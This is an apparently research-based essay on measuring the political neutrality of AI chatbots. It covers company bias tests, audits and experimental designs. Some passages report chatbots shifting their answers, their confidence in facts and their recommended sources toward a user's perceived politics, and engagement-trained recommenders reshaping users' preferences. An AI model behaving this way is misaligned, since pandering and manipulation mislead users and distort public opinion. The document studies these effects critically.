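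Sadurski replied that the baseline should be what each side could reasonably expect. Iwasa objected that reasonable expectations depend on people's assumptions. Some chatbot users, for example, expect a direct answer to a political question, while others expect the AI to stay out of politics.

Raz's argument rules out calling an answer neutral without naming a baseline, but some baselines are still more useful than others for a particular decision. A company choosing between two versions of an answer needs to compare their effects with each other, while a government deciding whether to put a chatbot on its election website needs to compare the chatbot's effects with those of the pages voters would otherwise read.

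### Penalising departures from a "safe" shift

Designers of recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, have to pick a baseline as well. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worry that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to change people's tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. They don't try to define a bad change. They choose changes that they consider reasonably safe and measure how far the system's users depart from them:

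distance = total, over everything a user chooses, of (its value under their actual preferences − its value under the "safe" preferences)

If someone now values a video at 8 but would have valued it at 3 had their tastes followed the safe course, that video adds 5 to the distance.

Carroll and colleagues propose two versions of "safe". In one, people keep the preferences they started with. In the other, their preferences shift "naturally", as they would if the system showed them content at random. Ideally, the researchers would use the preferences of a person who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it, but nobody can collect such data, so they use random content instead.

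They then trained a system to choose content that scored well under the user's current, original and "natural" preferences at once. They tested it on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. The table compares this system with one trained only for long-term engagement.

| Preferences used to value the chosen content | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
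| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their "natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only system changed simulated users until they enjoyed things that would have been worthless to them before. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. These results assume that the designers know exactly how users' tastes change. When the system had to learn this from past behaviour, the penalised version still had a much higher combined total on the three scores than the engagement-only version, 15.5 compared with 3.4. But the researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation would increase engagement, and real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

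Each definition of "safe" contains a judgment about which influences are acceptable. Using people's original preferences as the baseline makes all change suspect, including change that comes from learning something, and Carroll and colleagues say they would not want a system that tried to keep preferences static. Using random content as the baseline assumes that whatever is available is harmless. If three-quarters of the available videos about the minimum wage opposed a rise, random viewing could push people against it, and the method would count that push as natural. In the simulation, random content did make preferences drift, in the opposite direction from the engagement-only system.

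It is also unclear what would count as random content for a chatbot. It could be a random selection of web pages on the topic, but some of those would be false, and the method would then penalise an accurate answer for differing from them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts can be complete. They intend it mainly to flag systems that need a closer look.

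### Giving each group a different answer

Suppose an answer about the minimum wage would raise workers' support by 5 points and owners' by 2. A company that wanted to affect both groups equally could write a separate version for each. It could leave out a fact that workers find persuasive, so that their support rises by only 2 points, or add arguments to the owners' version until their support rises by 5. Either way, the company would be deciding how much true information to give people, or how hard to persuade them, based on their job.

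Patten's own proposal, *neutrality of treatment*, offers a reason not to do this. He compares a philanthropist who gives two projects equal money with one who gives each whatever it needs to be equally successful. He thinks a neutral state should usually act like the first. If a town lets anyone book a field for the team sport of their choice, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if too few people play cricket to make up a game. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can treat workers and owners equally even though its answer affects them unequally.

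However, giving everyone the same answer isn't enough to make it neutral. In another of Patten's examples, a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. The law is the same for everybody but less accommodating to the second way of life. An answer that gives the case for a wage rise in detail and the case against it in one sentence would have the same fault, even if everyone received it.

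Neutrality of treatment requires a way to compare what each side receives without looking at the effects. This is easy with money and tax rates but much harder with an answer, because one strong argument can outweigh three weak ones, and the usual way to judge an argument's strength is to see whom it persuades.

Tailoring would also be difficult. The company would have to know or guess each reader's occupation, party and age, and adjust the answer for several groups at once. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, knowing about the reader made an AI only slightly more persuasive, so it would probably be easier to make two groups' views shift equally by giving one group a less persuasive answer than by giving the other a more persuasive one. If a worker and an owner compared their answers, both might reasonably stop trusting the chatbot.

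Tailoring an answer to what people already know is easier to defend. The shop owner doesn't need an explanation of payroll costs, but the teacher might. The aim is to leave readers equally well informed, which often requires changing some readers' views more than others', because some have more to learn.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think true political neutrality is impossible, partly because even a moderate answer is a political position, closer to moderates' views than to anyone else's. Iwasa makes a similar point with numbers. If one person wants a state to provide −4 units of something and another wants 6, providing 1 is equally far from both. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the three distances almost equal, but it would be far from what any of them wants.

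They also argue that nobody could confirm that an AI was neutral, because intentions are hidden and effects are uncertain. The argument about effects is weaker for AI than for governments. A company can randomly assign two versions of an answer to thousands of people and compare the effects, but a state can rarely test its constitution this way.

Fisher and colleagues still think developers should get as close to neutrality as they can, and they suggest eight techniques for doing so. They take from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. But as Iwasa reads him, Raz thought a state could not even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good.

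| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | People may go without information they need |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts but no direct answer | It can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
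| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike for all users and for comparable topics | Answers can't fit individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own bias | It can strengthen that bias |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's general biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many AI systems with different biases | People may face a confusing mass of contradictory answers |

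Even a plain fact can suggest a view. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the AI replies that the current share is 30%, they may think the AI endorses that figure.

The eight techniques have different aims, so a company can't simply use them all. Uniform neutrality means giving a Democrat and a Republican the same answer, while reflective neutrality means giving each an answer that suits their politics. Reflective neutrality might leave average opinion unchanged if the two sides were the same size and moved equally far in opposite directions, but it would widen the gap between them. A diverse set of systems could do the same if people chose systems that agreed with them. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues thought such a set had yet to emerge, because most models leaned liberal.

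Someone also has to decide which questions call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought a direct answer was appropriate. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. Patten would probably agree with the researchers, since he thinks a state has no reason to be neutral towards views that deny other people a fair chance to live as they choose.

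Iwasa thinks the need for such decisions proves that neutrality has no neutral foundation, because anyone who defends it must appeal to some contested view of politics. Patten agrees that its foundation isn't neutral but doesn't consider this a defect. He bases neutrality on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to pursue their own aims, and thinks other important values can sometimes outweigh it. A company could likewise admit that it is neutral on many questions because it values its users' independence and accurate information.

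### Judging how people change their minds

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues judge an AI's influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls, in which participants study an issue, hear from competing experts and discuss it with others. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide which way opinion should move. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that deliberation is a legitimate way to change one's mind. Because participants hear from competing experts, what they learn should bear some relation to the truth. They also change their minds mainly because they recognise good reasons, which respects their independence. The process isn't unfair just because one party moves further than the other.

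The researchers caution that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. They also note that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, that people in other traditions may not share it, and that all the data came from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and they left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

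An AI might sometimes do better than a deliberative poll, for instance by giving its users an important fact that the poll's participants never heard. The users could then move in the opposite direction from the participants for a good reason. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that would benefit the company that made the AI.

They also don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They describe the standard as one of process, but the benchmark compares results, mainly the average change in support for each proposal. A chatbot could produce the same average change with flattery or one-sided arguments. Training it to match that change would mean steering users towards a conclusion chosen in advance, and the polls are trustworthy only because nobody chose the participants' conclusions for them.

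Even if AI conversations and deliberation produce the same average change in opinion, that average can hide other effects, such as the wider spread of opinion after the AI conversations in *DeliberationBench*. Using deliberation as a standard for judging AI therefore still involves deciding which features of the result matter.

### Where neutrality conflicts with accuracy

Suppose a wage rise would eliminate 10 jobs in every 1,000. Workers make up 60% of the readers, and they all think it would eliminate 2. The owners all think it would eliminate 30. A chatbot gives the correct figure, and everyone believes it.

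| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' estimate | 2 | 10 |
| Owners' estimate | 30 | 10 |
| Average estimate | 13.2 | 10 |
| Gap | 28 | 0 |
| Spread | 13.7 | 0 |
| Share who expect fewer than 5 job losses | 60% | 0% |

This answer misses all six targets. The chatbot could bring everyone to the same figure and keep the average at 13.2 only by giving a false figure. If the groups moved by the same amount, at most one could reach the truth, because their errors were 28 jobs apart. An accurate answer can meet some of the targets by luck. For instance, the average stays fixed if two equally large groups are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. But a company that insisted on any of the six targets for factual beliefs would sometimes have to leave people misinformed.

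An AI can be accurate and still be balanced in how it handles evidence. A Bayesian reader who doesn't yet know what a study found can't expect an honest report of it to move their confidence in a particular direction (the martingale property). A company could therefore check whether its AI would have reported the opposite finding just as readily and prominently. An AI that passed this test could still move millions of people in the same direction once the finding was known.

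Attitudes have no correct value, so neutrality about them conflicts less directly with accuracy. The two still conflict because people's attitudes often depend on what they believe. If readers learn that a wage rise eliminates fewer jobs than they thought, many will support it more. A chatbot could then keep average support fixed only by leaving out that fact or by pushing people the other way.

An answer can more easily be neutral about value priorities, since people can learn the number of lost jobs without changing how much they care about equality or freedom. Still, the shop owner gave equality more weight after reading a true sentence about low-paid workers, and an equally accurate answer that began with the burden on small firms might have affected him differently. A company could put accuracy first and then, among equally accurate and complete answers, choose the one that shifts users'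 value priorities least from a published baseline. That policy is consistent, but it would be neutral only about value priorities and only relative to that baseline. Support for a wage rise could still change as people learned the facts.

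## What current neutrality tests measure

Testers can check an AI's neutrality by examining the wording of its answers, asking readers whether the answers seem slanted, or measuring whether readers change their minds. AI companies' own tests and most independent audits examine wording. A few researchers have asked readers, but this measures how slanted an answer seems, which can differ from its effect on readers' views.

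### What companies want from their chatbots

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. Under the version of 27 October 2025, ChatGPT must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes hiding relevant facts, emphasising one side and refusing to discuss controversial topics. On moral questions such as euthanasia, ChatGPT should normally give context without taking a side, but it should plainly condemn slavery and genocide. OpenAI has since updated the document, for instance by adding principles for teenagers, as described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

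This is mainly neutrality of aim, so a chatbot could follow the rule and still shift public opinion. The rules also leave room for disagreement about what counts as a balanced answer. Under these rules, ChatGPT should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These two standards would conflict if, for example, most people believed that a wage rise eliminates many jobs but most studies found that it doesn't.

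Anthropic sets out similar aims for its model in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to put each side's case in words that side would accept. In its 2026 constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic explains that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

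These defaults do not apply to every product built on the two companies' models. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own perspectives, and OpenAI lets businesses instruct its models to argue for one side of a political issue.

### How the companies test for bias

OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a month before Anthropic published its own.

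| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with opposing political perspectives in each pair |
| What counts | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions, one-sided coverage, needless refusals | Mainly whether both requests get equally helpful answers; also mentions of opposing views, and refusals |
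| Who scores it | An OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking | An Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Score | 0 to 1, lower is better | Percentage, higher is better |
| Pass mark | None | None |
| Left out | Answers that use web search | Longer conversations and politics outside the US |

On OpenAI's bias test, the GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models showed more bias in response to angry liberal questions than to angry conservative ones. Nobody can say how much bias a score of 0.1 represents in ordinary terms. Even the sample answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

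OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed any sign of political bias. But most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't fully comparable because Claude ran with its usual background instructions, which told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably affect the results.

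A high score also doesn't mean that any single answer is balanced. Suppose the warehouse worker asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and the shop owner asks for one against it. If both get three strong paragraphs, the two essays are even-handed as a pair, but each person has read only the case they already believed. Anthropic measures mentions of opposing views separately, and those scores were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5. A low score here isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side in it. But a chatbot could score 100% for even-handedness while its users' opinions moved further apart.

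The political scientist Andrew Hall, writing for Free Systems, objects that both companies use their own models as judges. A model with a slant may not detect the same slant in an answer, and the public has little reason to trust a company that grades its own work. Anthropic checked a sample with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's own model on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. Still, two models trained on similar text could agree because they miss the same slant. They also sometimes applied the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

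### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, with possible exceptions for national security systems. This is another rule about aims because it prohibits only what developers do intentionally. It does not cover the public's use of AI.

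*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in December 2025, tells agencies how to apply the order. Companies that want federal contracts must measure their models' political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and some uses are exempt, such as a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*).

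Hickok (2026), an AI policy specialist, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. A vendor could presumably submit a test like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and two vendors could report scores that aren't comparable.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating effects. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim *or the effect* of seriously distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An accurate answer about the minimum wage that changed workers' and owners' views by different amounts would not meet these conditions. The ban is a legal standard for judging particular cases and doesn't give companies a score to report.

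### Asking readers whether answers are slanted

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge how 24 models answered questions on 30 political topics, as described in the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants compared unlabeled answers side by side and made 180,126 judgments in all. This test had no pass mark either, though a model could be statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

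*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, people judged the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek to be about neutral.

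An answer rated neutral on average may still not seem fair to both sides. If Republicans placed an answer one point left of center and Democrats placed it one point right, the average would be zero and neither party would think it fair. In a later run of the study, covering the major models of late summer 2025, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw some in three of the five models. When both parties see an answer as leaning left, moving it to the right should make it seem fairer to Republicans and, up to a point, to Democrats.

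The researchers instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers mentioned both sides more often, and people, especially Republicans, found them less slanted. Readers also trusted them more and rated them more highly. In the later run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers judged unslanted. That pattern alone is weak evidence, because people may call an answer unslanted just because they like it, but the neutrality instruction changed the answers themselves.

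Hall accepts that perceived fairness is not the same as accuracy. The questions were mostly about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Where the facts are clear, readers may see a correct answer as biased. A company that trained its chatbot only to seem fair would then have a reason to make that answer less clear.

### What tests through developer interfaces miss

Researchers usually test a model through its *API*, a connection that lets programmers send it questions directly. This is cheap and easy to repeat. But people who open ChatGPT or Gemini use a product that gives the model the company's instructions, lets it use tools such as web search, and may draw on stored information about the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory off, a model can often access the user's full name, rough location and usage data.

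A test's own instructions can also make answers more one-sided. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a Washington Post test that had told the model, among other things, to keep its answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present both sides. Without that limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without any of the test's instructions, it fell to 34%.

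In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues also tested models through an API. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a social media post. They wrote neutral, supportive and opposing versions of each request. Six models produced 148,302 responses in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. Another AI model then rated each text from 2 (entirely for the proposal) to −2 (entirely against it), and the researchers compared the average ratings with the positions of the eight parties in the Swedish parliament.

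Given neutral requests, the ChatGPT model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok mostly wrote one-sided supporting text on 50. All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically clear margin. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports no clear party preference overall, with Grok standing apart on migration, crime and gender.

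The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. The parties' positions are scored 2, 1, −1 or −2, never 0. A chatbot that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on everything, and would come out closest to the party with the mildest positions. Some of the "neutral" requests also lean one way. One of the paper's examples asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording may help explain why no model mostly opposed any proposal. The researchers have not finished checking the AI's ratings against human ones.

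An average near the middle can also come from texts that take very different positions. Grok averaged −0.46, mildly against, on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Of its 77 responses, 11 were entirely in favour, 20 were entirely against and 25 were balanced, and most of the rest leaned against. Two people who asked it for different kinds of text could have received opposite one-sided arguments.

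Grok got different results on three tests of political neutrality. On Anthropic's test it was about as even-handed as Claude, Hall's American readers judged it the most left-wing of the major models, and in Sweden it leaned further towards conservative positions than the other five models. Its developer released new versions between the tests, which may explain some of the difference. But the tests also measured different things. Anthropic's measured whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask, Hall's which side it seems to favour when nobody has taken one, and the Swedish test where its texts fall among that country's parties.

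### Testing the answers people actually get

In its audit before the November 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project used a browser extension to send questions through 160 volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts instead of the API. The audit found that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations.

To separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation, the researchers measured how much an answer with memory differed in slant from one without it, then subtracted the typical difference between two answers in the same setting. The remaining difference, in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect was largest for questions about news. Memory made no substantial difference to the tone of answers or the sources they cited.

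Two of the published examples show that a shift towards the user's party can make an answer more biased or less. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for. The two AI judges scored the answer 0, or neutral, with memory off, and −3, as far towards the Democrats as possible, with memory on. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. His answer also moved towards his party, but a wording test would have scored the personalised version as better.

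A test that judges each answer separately would almost certainly miss an average shift of 0.1 points. Averaging over all users would also miss it if answers to Democrats moved 0.1 points one way and answers to an equal number of Republicans moved 0.1 points the other. The chatbot's average slant would not change, but Democrats and Republicans would be reading slightly different accounts of the same election.

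The shift also seems to conflict with OpenAI's own rules. In ChatGPT, personalisation should never override any rule above the lowest level of authority, and the objectivity rule is one level higher. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but an earlier conversation about politics doesn't count as a request for one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. The audit's results are also preliminary, because the researchers are running further experiments and expect that some of the numbers may change.

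*AI Pandering* (2026) reports much stronger effects. In the study, AI models played people with various political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources, depending on who they seemed to be talking to. The effect was strongest with characters who had extreme views.

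Both audits may be right. A conversation gives a chatbot far more information about the user than a single question about a Senate race does, and an AI playing a partisan probably reveals its politics more consistently than most people would. The higher figures are therefore better evidence of what these chatbots can do than of what a typical user gets. Neither audit measured whether anyone's opinion changed.

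### Why passing a test doesn't predict the effect

Suppose a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage gives one argument for raising it and one against. The arguments are equally long, equally well sourced and free of loaded words. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each argument moves readers who hadn't heard it before 5 points toward its side and has no effect on readers who had.

| | New to the argument for | New to the argument against | Average change | Support before and after |
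|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20% | 80% | 1 − 4 = −3 | 60, then 57 |
| Owners | 60% | 20% | 3 − 1 = +2 | 40, then 42 |

The answer moves the two groups in opposite directions and by different amounts, even though it would pass any reasonable test of wording and both groups might well call it fair. Here the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15. If the workers had mostly been new to the argument for a rise, and the owners to the argument against it, with the same percentages, the answer would have widened the gap to 25.

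Suppose the chatbot replies that of course the minimum wage should rise and that only greedy bosses disagree. This reply expresses a political opinion, leaves out one side and insults some readers, so it fails OpenAI's criteria, and most people would call it slanted. But it contains no fact or argument that anyone could learn from. Readers who think the chatbot would have written this regardless of the truth have no reason to change their minds, and perhaps none of them do.

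In the experiment with history summaries, GPT-4o's deliberately conservative summaries had no clear effect on liberals or moderates, while its default summaries still shifted average opinion slightly.

Making answers seem fairer could increase their influence. Americans trusted the models more after the models were instructed to be neutral, and in the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT's politics, people who had less reason to trust it changed their minds less. If a company removed the obvious slant from its answers but left a subtle one, such as regularly putting the same side's best argument first, the remaining slant might influence more people than before.

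Tests of wording would still be needed even if we measured the effect on readers. The rant about greedy bosses is a bad answer even if it changes nobody's views, because the person who asked still knows nothing about wage law. But finding out how the balanced answer affected the workers and the owners requires asking people questions, as in Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls.

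## How a platform could monitor shifts in its users' values

*Aggregate value drift* is any change over time in the distribution of values across a platform's users. A company can detect this drift by asking users about their values, but their answers won't show why it happened. To know its AI's influence, the company also has to work out how much of the drift the AI caused.

### What to measure

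For any group of users, the AI's part in the drift is:

AI's effect = the group's average score now − the average it would have now under the baseline

The score might be the importance people give to equality relative to freedom. The baseline might be a web search, an older model or no AI, and the company should commit to one before it sees any results. The effect on the whole population is the average of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of users. The company needs the group figures too, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the average. It can also measure the effect on the spread of scores or the gap between groups, instead of on the average score.

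Nobody can observe the last term of the formula, and a trend in users' opinions is a poor substitute for it. Suppose a company surveys a new sample of users every January, and the average importance they give to security rises from 46 to 50 out of 100. News of a war could have caused the rise, like the union campaign in the minimum wage example.

The rise could also come entirely from changes in who uses the product. If users under 40 score 40 on average and older users score 60, a user base that is 70% under 40 averages 46. If older people join until the two groups are the same size, the average rises to 50 even though no one's values have changed.

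Comparing users with non-users would remove the effect of the war, but people choose whether to use an AI. A demanding new job, for example, could lead someone both to use a chatbot more and to care more about achievement.

### Following the same people

A survey panel solves the problem of changing membership. The company, or preferably an outside research body, asks a random sample of users to consent to repeated surveys. It surveys the same people every few months, including those who have stopped using the AI, and measures their values with a questionnaire such as Schwartz's.

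The surveys should detect both lasting shifts and brief ones like those Rahman and colleagues found. The research body could send the surveys at random times and record how long ago each person last used the AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence that simply asking people about their values can change those values, so some panel members should answer only once, at the end.

Such a panel would create a sensitive record, since a person's values can reveal their politics or religion and would be useful to advertisers. OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). As a safeguard, the research body could keep the survey answers and the company could keep the chats, with both releasing only group averages. They would have to leave out very small groups,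 since an average of three people reveals a lot about each of them.

Even a perfect panel survey can't separate the AI's influence from that of the news or a new job. To do that, the platform has to randomly assign which answers users get.

### Giving users different versions

A platform could prepare two equally accurate versions of its AI, for instance one that starts with the benefits of a policy and one that starts with the drawbacks. It would randomly assign each consenting user to one version for several months, then survey both groups about their values. It should assign people rather than individual chats, because the effects of repeated answers may build up.

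This design measures the difference between the two versions' effects, so it can't detect any influence they share. If one version raises the importance users place on freedom by 3 points compared with a web search and the other raises it by 2, the measured difference will be 1 point.

Facebook's owner, Meta, and outside academics ran experiments of this kind during the 2020 US presidential election. Princeton's school of public affairs describes one with 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers randomly chose some of them to see the newest posts first, while the others kept the platforms' usual algorithm.

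In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from some people's feeds. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, they conclude that the advertising had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes. An AI company could similarly switch off memory for randomly chosen users to find out whether personalised answers push Democrats and Republicans apart.

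The comparison version has to stay the same during the experiment, or researchers must at least know when it changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's usual algorithm around the 2020 election, some of them while the newest-first experiment was running. The original paper reported that people with the usual algorithm saw a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content than people with the newest-first feed. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that this share fell by about 24% under the usual algorithm after the changes. A good part of the reported advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures. The dates of most of the changes are still not public.

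A gradual release is a cheaper way to make the same kind of comparison. If a company gives a new model to a random tenth of its users a month before everyone else, the remaining users show what would have happened with the old one. This doesn't work if paying customers get the model first, since they probably differ from other users in income, age and other ways. The comparison also measures only the first month's effect, because it ends when everyone has the new model.

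### When users influence one another

People in an experiment's randomly assigned groups may talk to each other, which can make the difference between groups smaller than the effect of giving a new version to everyone. Suppose a new version raises support for a policy by 1 point among those who use it, half of all users get it, and everyone picks up a fifth of the average shift among the people they talk to. Users of both versions then gain an extra 0.1 points from conversation. The difference between the groups is still 1 point, but giving the version to everyone would raise support by 1.2 points.

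Assigning whole towns to one version would capture most of this extra influence, as long as people talk mainly to their neighbours. But people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional person from a town adds less new information. If differences between towns account for just 1% of the variation in people's values, and each town has 1,000 participants, the experiment needs about 11 times as many people as one that assigns individuals.

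### Paying people to stop

To measure the effect of a product as a whole, researchers can encourage a random group of people to use it or give it up. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) did this in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857 were in the main analysis. A random 27% of these received $150 for staying off Facebook for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first of those weeks, so that both groups would have a similar experience of taking part.

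Some people logged in anyway. Over the last five weeks, the payment reduced the share using Facebook on a given day by about 83%. To estimate the effect of not using Facebook at all, the researchers essentially divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. If the two groups' opinions differed by 0.025 standard deviations, the estimated effect would be 0.025 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.03 standard deviations. This estimate applies only to people whom $150 could persuade to stop.

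Leaving Facebook had no clear effect on *issue polarization*, which the researchers measured with eight political opinions, scored so that a higher number meant a stronger lean towards a person's own party. They could rule out an effect of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. In an earlier, smaller experiment before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook had reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that political news from other sources may have outweighed Facebook's influence in 2020, or that the choice of issues may have affected the result. A company could not safely assume that a result from one year would hold in a later one.

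The average may also have hidden a shift. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seemed to reduce it among strong Republicans, although the Republican result was not statistically clear. Allcott and colleagues note that this could happen if both sides had moved towards Democratic positions. If everyone moved 0.05 standard deviations in that direction, measured polarization would rise by 0.05 among Democrats and fall by 0.05 among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the overall index would not change.

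The result also depends on what people do instead. Those who left Facebook spent an estimated 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps, about a quarter of the time that others spent on the Facebook app. If people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini and both had the same slant, the experiment would show no effect even if the slant were influencing everyone in it. Researchers could instead pay people to give up every chatbot, but more people would probably refuse or cheat.

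### Who controls the experiment

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside academics as having full operational and intellectual independence. They took no money from Meta, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Members of the project called it a successful model for working with companies.

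Michael Wagner, a professor who was the project's independent monitor for three years, disagrees. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he calls the research trustworthy but describes the arrangement as "independence by permission". Meta paid for the studies and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics could not analyse the raw data themselves, and Meta did not let them invent new features that might reduce polarization.

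Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have had some network data. Wagner could not tell whether there had been a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers also recommended first finishing the experiments they expected to show small effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so the recommendation may have been innocent.

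The emergency changes to the algorithm fit Wagner's criticism, because although the academics controlled their analysis of the experiment, Meta still controlled the product they were studying. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers did not discuss them widely.

### How many people it takes

Even very small effects on values could matter. *Affective polarization*, the gap between how Americans feel about their own party and the other one, has grown by an average of about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978. If opinions on an evenly divided question follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves about 0.8% of people from one side to the other.

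For an effect of *d* standard deviations, the usual formula is:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

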